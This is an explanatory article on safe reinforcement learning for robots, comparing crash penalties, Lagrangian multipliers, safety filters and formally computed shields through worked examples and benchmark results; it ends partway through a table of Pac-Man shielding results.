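# Separating safety from task learning in reinforcement learning: recovery policies, safety layers, shields and fallback controllers

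## How heavy penalties lead to standing still, and what separating safety changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. When engineers use it to control robots or vehicles, some of the errors do real damage. The simplest way to discourage them is to subtract points for each accident. But if the deduction is heavy, the program can learn to do nothing, because a robot that stays still loses no points. The main alternative is to have one learned rule pursue the task and a separate mechanism block or replace its dangerous actions.

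### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent. At each step it observes the state of its environment, which for a robot might include its position, its speed and whatever its sensors detect nearby. It then picks an action and receives a reward, a single number that can be negative. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions (or into probabilities of actions), and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, describes this as agents trying things, seeing what works and doing more of it. During training, an agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, which researchers call exploration. An untrained robot arm can flail about near people while it explores.

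Later rewards usually count for less. Designers multiply a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 twenty steps ahead is worth about 8.2 now. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and training aims to maximize the expected return. The value of an action in a given state is the expected return after taking it.

A constraint violation is an event the designer wants to rule out, such as a collision or a dropped object. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) label each state 1 if it violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, and keep this label separate from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) had already argued for such a split in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, partly because prohibitions carry over from one task to another. A rule against striking people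 applies to every job, while a reward for assembling widgets is of little use for any other.

### What a crash should cost

For example, a robot at one end of a busy corridor might receive a reward of 10 for crossing, a penalty of P for crashing, and 0 for staying put. If its policy crashes with probability p, the average reward per attempt is 10(1 − p) − Pp. This ignores discounting, which would change the figures slightly but not the argument. In this example, a skilled policy crashes in 2% of its attempts and a beginner in 30%.

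| Policy | Crash probability | Value at P = 20 | Value at P = 100 | Value at P = 1000 | Break-even P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 2% | 9.4 | 7.8 | −10.2 | 490 |
| Beginner | 30% | 1.0 | −23 | −293 | about 23 |

The last column is the penalty at which crossing and staying put have the same expected return, 10(1 − p)/p. The skilled policy gets across 49 times for every crash and the beginner only 2.3 times. Each successful crossing offsets 10 points of penalty, so the break-even penalty is 10 times these numbers.

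A designer who means "never crash" may set P very high, but at P = 1000 crossing is not worth the risk even for the skilled policy. Ray and colleagues say that too small a penalty teaches unsafe behaviour, that with too severe a one the agent "may fail to learn anything", and that nobody can work out the right value from the safety requirement before training. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example of a robot that has to reach the far side of a pond, where the shortest route is also the riskiest. If the incentive to stay dry is too strong, the robot never gets there.

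This problem is serious for robots that learn to move among pedestrians. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) note in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that large collision penalties can encourage freezing, where the robot stops, stalls or refuses to progress even though it could do the task safely. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) still lists freezing as a frequent fault of planners trained by reinforcement learning. When people surround the robot, most nearby actions count as risky, so it halts.

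### Standing still by choice and by mistake

The table holds two quite different reasons for standing still, and they call for different remedies.

At P = 1000, staying put is the true optimum. The skilled policy cannot get its crash rate below 2%, and at that rate the expected penalty outweighs the reward for crossing, so more training would not make crossing worthwhile. This fits the theory. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that some finite penalty is enough to make optimal policies safe, and *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty at which an optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. In the corridor, the policy that minimises that probability is never to enter. Staying put counts as freezing if some better mechanism could remove the remaining 2% risk, because the agent is then missing a safe way across. If nothing could, and a crash really is a hundred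 times as bad as a crossing is good, the robot is right to stay where it is.

At P = 100, staying put is a mistake, since a skilled policy would earn 7.8 per attempt. But the agent starts out unskilled, when each crossing is worth −23 on average and one crash cancels ten successes. If it then avoids the corridor, it gets no more practice, so it never lowers its crash rate to 2% or learns what crossing would be worth at that rate. For these two crash rates, any penalty between about 23 and 490 can trap the agent in this way.

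The same asymmetry occurs whenever a learner chooses its own samples. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses it as the hot stove effect. A learner corrects its error about an overrated option by trying it again, but it avoids underrated options and so leaves those errors in place. In his example, an option's payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if those two averaged above zero, or one more if they did not. Its final estimate averages −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up with an estimate below zero, although none of them has mishandled the data.

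In that example the bias grows in proportion to the spread of the payoffs, which heavier penalties increase. Raising P from 100 to 1000 raises the standard deviation of the skilled policy's payoff from about 15 to about 141. Denrell's figures do not carry over to the corridor, because he assumes a bell curve there and corridor payoffs do not follow one. But he proves that, for any distribution, the average estimate is too low when better early results lead to more sampling. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but an agent that has stopped moving collects no more samples, so its bias remains.

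*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows penalties leading an agent to stand still in *Island Navigation*, a toy grid environment. The agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode and brings a penalty. The researchers trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. After some early penalties, the network gave low values to nearly every action, and the agent settled into shuttling between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. (The environment has no action for staying in place, so shuttling is as close as the agent can get to standing still.) Another agent, given the distance to the nearest water as an extra input, kept exploring and learned to reach the goal. Both agents faced the same penalty and the same islands, so standing still cannot have been the best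 policy.

Mani and colleagues reset the network during training to try to make the agent forget its early experience and explore afresh. Failures rose sharply, and performance did not improve much.

In another of their experiments, a simulated hand has to turn a pen to a given angle without dropping it, and the training method tries to keep expected drops below a limit. As the researchers lowered the limit, drops became rarer and performance fell. At a limit of 0.01, roughly one drop in a hundred episodes, the hand no longer moved. The researchers attribute this to the early penalties, and they may well be right. But it is also possible that the method could not have found a policy that turns the pen with so few drops, in which case holding still was the best way to meet the limit. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

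An agent can get trapped even when it knows the rewards and costs exactly, only because of the order in which training corrects its behavior. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows this with a problem that has just two decisions. In the corridor, they would be whether to go through the door and, once inside, whether to move carefully or carelessly. Going in and moving carefully is perfectly safe and earns the reward. But Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known training method, prioritizes reducing violations as long as any remain. While the agent is still sometimes careless, going in more often would cause more violations, so the probability of going in can never rise above its starting value. An agent that starts by entering three times in ten will never earn more than three tenths of what the best safe policy earns.

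### Putting a filter in the corridor

A safety filter is any mechanism that checks the action proposed by the task policy (the learned rule that pursues the task reward) and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Suppose a filter in the corridor turns every would-be crash into a harmless stop. An attempt now earns either 10 or nothing. It is worth 9.8 on average to the skilled policy and 7 to the beginner, whatever the value of P, because there are no crashes to penalize. The beginner has a reason to keep trying and so gets practice.

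*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment, so the task policy learns in an environment already made safe. In experiments the paper reviews, agents learned faster this way. The paper also proves that a perfectly permissive filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, does not reduce eventual performance. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes a practical advantage: the filter's correction reveals an unsafe action before any violation happens, and the size of the correction measures how unsafe the action was.

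Safety now depends heavily on the filter. Suppose it misses one would-be crash in ten, so that the beginner still crashes in 3% of its attempts. If the designer has kept a penalty of 1000 in the reward, an attempt is worth 7 − 30 = −23, the same as with no filter and a penalty of 100, and the agent stops moving again. If the designer has removed the penalty, the task policy keeps trying to cross and still crashes 3% of the time, because a crash loses it only the reward of 10.

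An overcautious filter fails in the opposite direction. If it vetoes every attempt to cross the corridor, the agent earns 0 as before, this time because of the filter's caution. From outside, the vetoed robot looks the same as the penalised one, but each of its attempts produces an override, a step at which the filter executes a different action from the one proposed. The penalised robot has no filter and therefore no overrides. This difference may fade with time, because a task policy that earns 0 whether it proposes crossing or waiting has no reason to keep proposing to cross.

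Mechanisms of this kind do freeze in practice. Zhang and colleagues discuss Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, a standard rule-based method that computes which velocities will keep a robot clear of its neighbours. In a dense crowd there is often no such velocity, so the robot halts, even though the method uses no penalty or learning. The method is not strictly a filter, because it chooses the velocity itself, but a filter that allowed only those velocities would halt in the same place. Zhang and colleagues trained their own learned policy among 11 to 16 pedestrians in an arena three metres square. In tests with up to 21 pedestrians, it froze far less and reached the goal in more than 99% of runs, but it did so without a collision in only 86%.

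The same criticism applies to learned filters. Mani and colleagues tested a method that rejects actions using a safety critic, a learned estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state will lead to a future violation. The method satisfied the constraints better than the one it was compared with, but did worse at the task.

### A budget for accidents, or none at all

How much a filter has to block depends on which of two safety requirements it must meet. The first is a budget on expected violations, which limits their average number. This is usually formalised as a constrained Markov decision process, in which every violation has a cost and the agent maximises its return while keeping the expected total cost at or below a threshold d. OpenAI's example is a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Instead of fixing the fine in advance, the designer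 picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. The second requirement is an absolute constraint, which allows no violation on any run, so the probability of ever reaching a failure state must be zero.

In the corridor, a budget of one crash per fifty attempts lets the skilled policy cross every time. If the budget is halved, the policy can cross only half the time, for an average reward of 4.9. Under an absolute constraint, it cannot cross as long as there is any chance of a crash, however large the reward.

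Much of the research uses a budget that limits the average cost of safety violations per episode. A typical budget in *Safety Gymnasium*, a widely used collection of simulated tasks, is 25, as Wagner and colleagues point out, and episodes last 1,000 steps in the navigation tasks that Hazra and colleagues ran there. Nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 250 would satisfy that budget. Wagner and colleagues find this reasonable for battery use or wear and tear, but unsuitable where a single violation is a catastrophe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an intermediate version, in which an episode's total cost must stay within the threshold with probability 1. This would rule out the episode with a cost of 250 but allow ten episodes with a cost of 25 each.

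Because costs cannot be negative, requiring an expected cost of zero is in theory the same as allowing no violations. But training methods designed for cost budgets work badly when the budget is zero. According to Wagner and colleagues, they either keep violating the constraint or become safe but perform the task very poorly, the same two failures that result from setting the penalty P too small or too large.

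A stricter objective helps, but it does not protect an agent that is still learning. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) trains against a condition that must hold at every step, and its final safety cost was near zero, but violations still peaked during the first 100,000 training steps. A filter can act from the first step if it already contains some information about what is dangerous.

### Four designs

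Four designs differ mainly in where that knowledge comes from and what happens to a bad action. A shield is a safety filter that engineers compute from a formal model of the environment and a formal safety rule. In the corridor, it would block any move that, according to the model, could lead to a crash. A safety layer changes the proposed action just enough to satisfy the constraints, for instance by bending the robot's course slightly away from a cart. A recovery policy is a learned policy that takes over to return the agent to low-risk states, perhaps by backing out of a narrow gap. A fallback controller is a trusted, usually hand-designed controller that takes over when nobody can show that the task policy is safe, and it might only brake.

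Any of the four safety mechanisms can help the agent make progress on the task or prevent it. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent switches to a conservative policy when its safety budget requires it, and earns a lower return for the rest of the run. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the filter in their own design may keep the agent safe, but ask how the task policy can still make progress behind it. The question for each design is whether separating safety from the task removes the excess caution or only moves it into the safety mechanism.

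## Deciding whether a penalty is enough

A penalty is far easier to build than a filter. The designer adds one number to the reward, and the finished policy runs without any extra components. It is therefore worth checking whether a penalty alone is enough before building any of the four mechanisms.

### When a fixed penalty works in theory

Failure can become unavoidable before it occurs. For example, a robot that has just driven off a shelf is still intact, but no action will stop it from hitting the floor. A safe set is a set of states from which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. The largest one, the maximal safe set, contains every state from which failure can still be avoided. *Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, uses this set to work out when a penalty is enough.

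The main conditions of their theorem are that the same action in the same state always has the same result, rewards are bounded, the agent starts inside the maximal safe set, and once it leaves that set, failure follows within some fixed number of steps. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty threshold above which every optimal policy avoids failure forever and earns as much as a safe policy can. Even a penalty a thousand times the threshold does no harm, because an optimal policy never incurs it.

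The theorem does not apply to the corridor, because whether the skilled policy crashes there depends on chance. If each action in a given state always had the same result and a safe route existed, the optimal policy would cross the corridor whatever the penalty.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* gives a short argument for how large the penalty has to be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps, after which the agent receives −C at every step for ever. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the most an unsafe action can bring is r_max for H steps and then −C. The least that staying safe can bring is r_min for ever. Staying safe is worth more whenever

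C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

A penalty of C at every step forever is worth the same as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that single penalty must exceed about 11 if failure follows within 10 steps, 173 if it can take 100 steps, and 15,000 if it can take 500. Discounting shrinks a distant penalty, so the designer has to make it larger. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which for the robot on the shelf is the moment it crosses the edge.

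The threshold also depends on the task reward. In one example, a simulated satellite must hold its altitude. If it earns a reward only when it is at rest at the right altitude, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 whenever it is near that altitude, however fast it is moving, it can collect rewards on a course that ends in failure, so the threshold rises to about 111.

### What the theorem leaves open

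The theorem compares optimal policies. A learner follows worse policies before it reaches an optimal one, and it learns about the penalty by incurring it, so the theorem does not limit failures during training.

It also doesn't guarantee that the learner reaches the optimum. The proof relies on the values of safe states being independent of the values of lost ones, but a neural network stores both in the same parameters. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case. They also warn that a very large penalty may lead to poor exploration, which fits the island experiment. In practice, they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. *ROSARL* tries to find this penalty automatically, by revising an estimate as the agent learns and applying the current estimate whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state.

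A fixed penalty also works badly with a budget for accidents. With a budget of one crash per hundred attempts, the skilled corridor policy should cross half the time, but no fixed penalty reliably produces this behaviour. Crossing every time is best when the penalty is below the break-even value of 490, and never crossing is best when it is above. At exactly 490, every mixture of the two is equally good, including those that exceed the budget. Massiani and colleagues give a two-state example with the same structure and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk.

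### Adjusting the penalty during training

The usual answer is to let training set the penalty. Lagrangian methods, which take their name from a classical technique for constrained optimisation, maximise J − λJ_C. Here J is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of violations, and the multiplier λ is the fine per unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the cost with the budget d and updates the multiplier:

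λ ← max(0, λ + K(J_C − d)).

The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while the agent is under budget. The step size K sets how fast the multiplier moves.

The multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls to the budget, and by then it may be far too high. Suppose the budget is 25, the step size is 0.01 and an untrained agent has a cost of 75 per episode. The multiplier rises by 0.5 per update and reaches 10 after twenty updates, when 4 would have been enough. It falls only while the agent is under budget, and by at most 0.25 per update, because costs cannot be negative. Even if the agent stops moving, the excess takes 24 updates to clear. During that time the agent is training against a penalty up to two and a half times the right size.

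A smaller budget prolongs this excess caution. With the same step size and a budget of 1, the same excess would take 600 updates to clear. With a budget of zero it would never clear, because the multiplier cannot fall. Wagner and colleagues point out that the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the update rule as what engineers call integral control, in which the correction depends on the sum of past errors. Such controllers tend to overshoot and oscillate. The researchers added two terms that are standard in industrial controllers:

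λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − J_C,previous)).

I is the running sum of past errors, which the algorithm keeps from going below zero. The first term shrinks as soon as costs fall and turns negative once the agent is under budget, so the penalty starts to drop before the running sum has come back down. The last term raises the penalty when costs are rising, even if they are still within the budget.

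In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the plain rule made costs swing above and below the budget. Adding the first term damped the swings and kept returns high. Raising the step size a hundredfold also removed the swings, but returns fell. The multiplier jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and Stooke and colleagues think this gave the agent too few steady periods in which to learn the task.

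Later evidence on the extra terms is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the two rules, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, both earned a reward of 2.91, with an average cost of 13.7 for the extended rule and 16.7 for the plain one. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the rule further, with a controller that also estimates disturbances and includes both earlier rules as special cases. This controller reduced oscillation, though so far only in simulation.

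Another remedy is to cap the multiplier, but the right cap varies widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1000 on five tasks and looked for the largest that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level. That maximum was 1 in a simple grid world, 10 for a car navigating to a goal and 30 for a simpler robot on the same kind of task. A designer who reuses a multiplier from one task on another could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

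A single multiplier also applies the same penalty weight in every state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, trains a network to give each state its own multiplier. The ideal value is zero in safe states, finite at the boundary of safety, and infinite where no safe option remains. A filter would need nearly the same information.

### Agents that gave up the task

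Wagner and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what these methods do under a strict limit. They trained eleven methods on *Safety Gymnasium* with a budget of zero, for 20 million steps and with five random starting points each. The table gives their results for six methods on two tasks: Point Goal, in which a robot has to reach a series of goals among hazards, and Car Circle, in which a car earns rewards by circling within a boundary.

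| Method | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: episodes without a violation | Car Circle: reward | Car Circle: episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 47% | 8.7 | 86% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 79% | 13 | 81% |
| RCPO | 0.00 | 85% | 11 | 90% |
| CPPO-PID | −2.3 | 81% | 1.3 | 91% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 86% | 0.96 | 99% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% | 7.5 | 99% |

The first four methods adjust a multiplier. CPPO-PID is Stooke and colleagues' method, CPO is Constrained Policy Optimization, and SB-TRPO is Wagner and colleagues' own method.

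Point Goal rewards movement towards the goal, so a robot that stood still would earn about zero. RCPO earned no more than that, and CPPO-PID and CPO earned less, which suggests that their robots tended to move away from the goals. These low rewards don't necessarily mean that the methods were too cautious, because SB-TRPO earned more but also had more episodes with violations. The comparison is clearer in Car Circle, where CPO and SB-TRPO both avoided violations in 99% of episodes but SB-TRPO earned nearly eight times as much. CPO was therefore giving up reward that it could have earned safely. CPPO-PID also earned little in Car Circle, and was less safe.

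Raising the budget from 0 to 15 did not solve the problem. On the easier tasks, including Car Circle, the comparison methods became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, rewards rose modestly, but safety clearly worsened.

Mani and colleagues found similarly poor results in a driving simulator with a limit of one on the cost per episode. CPO completed the route in 8.8% of attempts, and a Lagrangian method with the extra control terms did so in 7.6%. These figures do not show whether the cars stopped or crashed. When the researchers also gave CPO a learned estimate of how many steps away a violation was, its success rate rose to 47% and its total cost during training fell by about a quarter, so the low success rate was not necessary for safety.

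Scores like these may also result from unstable training, rather than excess caution. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), which also lowered the usual budget of 25 to zero, attributes the poor rewards of Lagrangian methods to this instability. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observed standing still more directly, in agents that have to reach a target at the lowest cost. When the signal for reaching the target was too weak, the agents hardly moved, with minimal cost and a very low success rate. Making the signal too strong sharply raised costs in one noisy environment and only marginally improved success.

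### Blocking an action instead of penalising it

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared penalties with a very simple filter. Their agents played a small real-time strategy game, earning 1 point for collecting a resource and 1 for bringing it home. At each step the agent picked a square on the map and gave an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so a randomly chosen square was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and 0.35% on a 24×24 map.

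Some agents received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid action. Others had a mask that set the probability of choosing an invalid unit or attack target to practically zero, though a few other kinds of invalid order remained possible. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the table gives average returns over four runs.

| Map | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask | Mask removed after training |
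|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a light penalty worked as well as the mask, but the heaviest one reduced the return to zero. Agents trained with it made no invalid choices of unit, but they also harvested nothing, like the robot that never enters the corridor. On the larger maps, agents failed with or without a penalty, mainly because valid actions were too rare for them to learn much from. The mask removed that difficulty, and agents found their first reward within about 0.1% of the training time on every map.

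The last column shows that the masked agents had not learned to avoid invalid actions, because training never adjusts the score of an action while the mask is blocking it. Without the mask, agents on the 16×16 map chose an invalid unit about 165 times per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps. They still earned more reward than most of the penalised agents, because the game ignores invalid orders. A robot that had relied on a filter in this way could have an accident each time it chose an unsafe action, so its filter would have to stay on after training.

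The comparison favours the mask because the rules of the game determine exactly which units are valid, so the mask never blocks a useful choice. Few safety filters are built from such complete information.

In some tasks, doing nothing is dangerous. *Planning or Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison for machine maintenance. In one version, a failure costs more during training than in the evaluation. In the other, a mask forbids waiting whenever a working bearing has less than 25% of its estimated life left. An overcautious agent here would make needless repairs.

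### Making the choice

A penalty is a sensible place to start when failures during training are harmless. Ray and colleagues noted in 2019 that most agents trained mainly or entirely in simulation, where a crash wastes only computing time. A penalty needs no model of the environment and no filter that might block safe actions. It can also work well. In a *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) test with a speed limit, several agents jointly controlled a four-legged robot. Adding a Lagrangian penalty cut the cost from 894 to zero and kept 57% of the reward. Some of the lost reward was unavoidable because the agents were rewarded for moving fast. When an agent trains on a real machine, however, a penalty cannot prevent the accidents the agent is supposed to learn from.

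It also matters whether a safe way to do the task exists. If an engineer can demonstrate one, perhaps by steering the robot by hand, an agent that stands still has failed to learn it, and a smaller penalty, better inputs or a filter may solve the problem. If nobody can find one, a filter that permits only safe actions will stop the robot, just as a heavy penalty would. The designer then has to change the task, change the equipment or accept some risk. Accepting some risk means setting a limit on it and using an adjustable multiplier on the penalty.

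A filter needs either a reliable model or records of past violations from which a safety critic can learn. With neither, a period of penalised training in simulation may be the best way to collect the data. Penalties and filters also combine well, because a penalty leaves some risk in the finished policy. Even SB-TRPO had violations in about a third of its Point Goal episodes, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when such a policy is deployed.

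A filter takes work to build and may not help on every robot. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) compared Lagrangian methods with hierarchical ones, which correct the policy's actions in a separate layer. The Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, but on robot arms they struggled to learn the task, while the hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety. The hierarchical methods struggled to learn safe behaviour at all on robots with many joints, such as a simulated four-legged ant.

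## Building a shield from a formal model

Engineers can compute a shield before the agent starts acting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method using the example of a 100-litre hot water tank that must never overflow or run dry.

Up to 1 litre flows out of the tank each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds after each switch. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. The agent has to learn when to open the valve to save energy, while the shield keeps the agent within the rules.

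### From a rule to a shield

The engineers first write the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The rule against overflowing is G(level < 100). The rule for a valve that has just closed is

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must also be closed in each of the two seconds after that.

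A shield of this kind can enforce only rules whose violation can be detected within a finite time. Engineers can therefore give it the rule "the robot crosses the corridor within a minute", but not "the robot eventually crosses the corridor", because a robot that has waited for an hour may still cross. Even with the first rule, no shield can guarantee that the robot meets the deadline if pedestrians can block the corridor for more than a minute.

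Software then turns the rules into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that records just enough of the past to detect a violation. In the valve example, the automaton has to record whether the valve is open and whether it last switched one, two or at least three seconds ago, which makes six combinations.

The engineers also supply an abstract model of the environment, which lists what can happen after each action but needs no probabilities. For the tank, it covers the water levels and how much the level can change in a second. The software pairs each state of the automaton with each state of the model, which gives 602 states in Alshiekh and colleagues' version.

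The next step is to treat control of the tank as a game. One player sets the valve, and an imaginary opponent chooses any flows that the model allows. The first player loses if the tank ever breaks a rule. A program marks the losing states, then marks any state in which every action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, which is the maximal safe set of the abstract model.

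The calculation for the tank is simple enough to do by hand. The level, in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99. It can rise by 2 litres a second while the valve is open and fall by 1 litre a second while the valve is closed.

| Seconds the valve must still keep its position | Highest safe level, valve open | Lowest safe level, valve closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 | 97 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 |
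| 3 (at the moment of switching) | 93 | 4 |

The shield therefore blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres and closing it when the level is below 4. It allows every action that is certain to keep the tank in the winning region. When the level is down to 1 litre and a closed valve is free to switch, the only such action is to open it, so a shield can force an agent to act as well as block its actions.

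### How the model sets the level of caution

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is as permissive as its model allows. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. Both this result and the safety guarantee depend on the model.

Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of 2. The shield still allows the agent to open it at 93 litres, and in the next three seconds 9 litres could flow in and flood the tank. In the game, the controller wins as soon as the tank departs from the model, so the safety proof no longer applies after that. Sensors may reveal the error, because the level rises faster than the model allows.

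Engineers can guard against such errors by making the model more pessimistic, but the shield then blocks more actions, some of which may be safe. If they assumed an inflow of up to 4 litres a second, the shield would block opening the valve above 87 litres. If the valve really lets in at most 2 litres a second, opening it at 90 litres is safe, but the agent could never learn a policy that does so.

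When engineers simplify a complicated environment, the resulting coarse model can make a shield too restrictive and keep the agent from finding its best policy (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*). More training cannot remove this excess caution because it comes from the model.

### Two placements and the first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

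The shield's replacement action may be safe but useless for the task. The agent can therefore submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. It picks an action from outside the list only if every action on the list is unsafe. A robot that prefers to go north, then east, then south would go east if there were a wall to the north.

The experiments tested shields on five tasks. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game, a submarine collects divers and has to surface for oxygen.

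| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Faster |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 seconds | Faster, with a better path in one version |
| Driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | Faster |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without divers | – | None |
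| Water tank | Level and switching rules | Under 1 second | Faster |

The shielded agents broke none of the rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. In the water tank, the shielded agents found an optimal policy much sooner than the unshielded ones.

In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, while a shielded agent and an unshielded agent without the large penalty both did. In the larger grid, only an agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty when the shield corrected it found the shortest path. Agents that submitted a single action or were penalized for corrections learned a worse path.

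Some of the extra speed came from how these agents learned. After each correction, an agent in the grid worlds updated its estimates for the rejected actions as well as the executed one, so it could learn about up to four actions in one step. The grid-world shields also had an exact model, which few real robots would have.

### When every action carries some risk

The tank shield can rule out accidents because the flows have firm limits. Pedestrians are less predictable, and a shield that tolerates no risk may block almost all of the agent's actions.

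In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested shielding on a 5×3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that considered only the task reward had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit. A zero-risk shield eliminated that risk but allowed only 2% of the agent's actions.

Probabilistic shields accept some risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) add probabilities to the model, estimated, for example, by observing how ghosts move in small Pac-Man mazes. A program called a model checker then computes the risk of each action, which is the probability that a violation will follow if the agent then behaves as safely as possible.

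With an absolute threshold λ, the shield allows an action if its risk is at most λ. With a relative threshold δ between 0 and 1, it allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action.

If δ is 0.5 and the safest action has a risk of 1%, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%. If the safest action has a risk of 20%, the shield allows up to 40%. An absolute threshold of 2% would block every action in the second case. When an absolute threshold does this, Könighofer and colleagues let the agent take the safest action.

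A relative threshold is too strict when the safest action has no risk. The shield then blocks every action that has any risk, unless δ is 0, which switches the shield off. Waiting outside the corridor has no risk, so this shield would keep the robot there forever. Heck and colleagues found the same in their tests, where a completely safe policy always existed and the relative shield allowed no risky choices at any setting. They also tried a version that allows a fixed amount of risk above that of the safest action, but it often blocked either nothing or as much as the zero-risk shield did.

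### Pac-Man, Snake and the size of the model

A model has a separate state for every combination of positions, so its size grows exponentially with the number of moving objects, a problem known as state explosion. A full model of the classic Pac-Man maze has about 10^50 states, because it also has to record which dots Pac-Man has eaten. Jansen and colleagues reduced the model to about 10^12 states by leaving out the dots, which affect the score but not the danger. They also looked only ten steps ahead and computed the risk from each ghost separately. The largest shield still took nearly six hours to compute.

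In their version of the game, Pac-Man earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point for each step and 500 if a ghost caught him. The table gives average results over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
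| 17×10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

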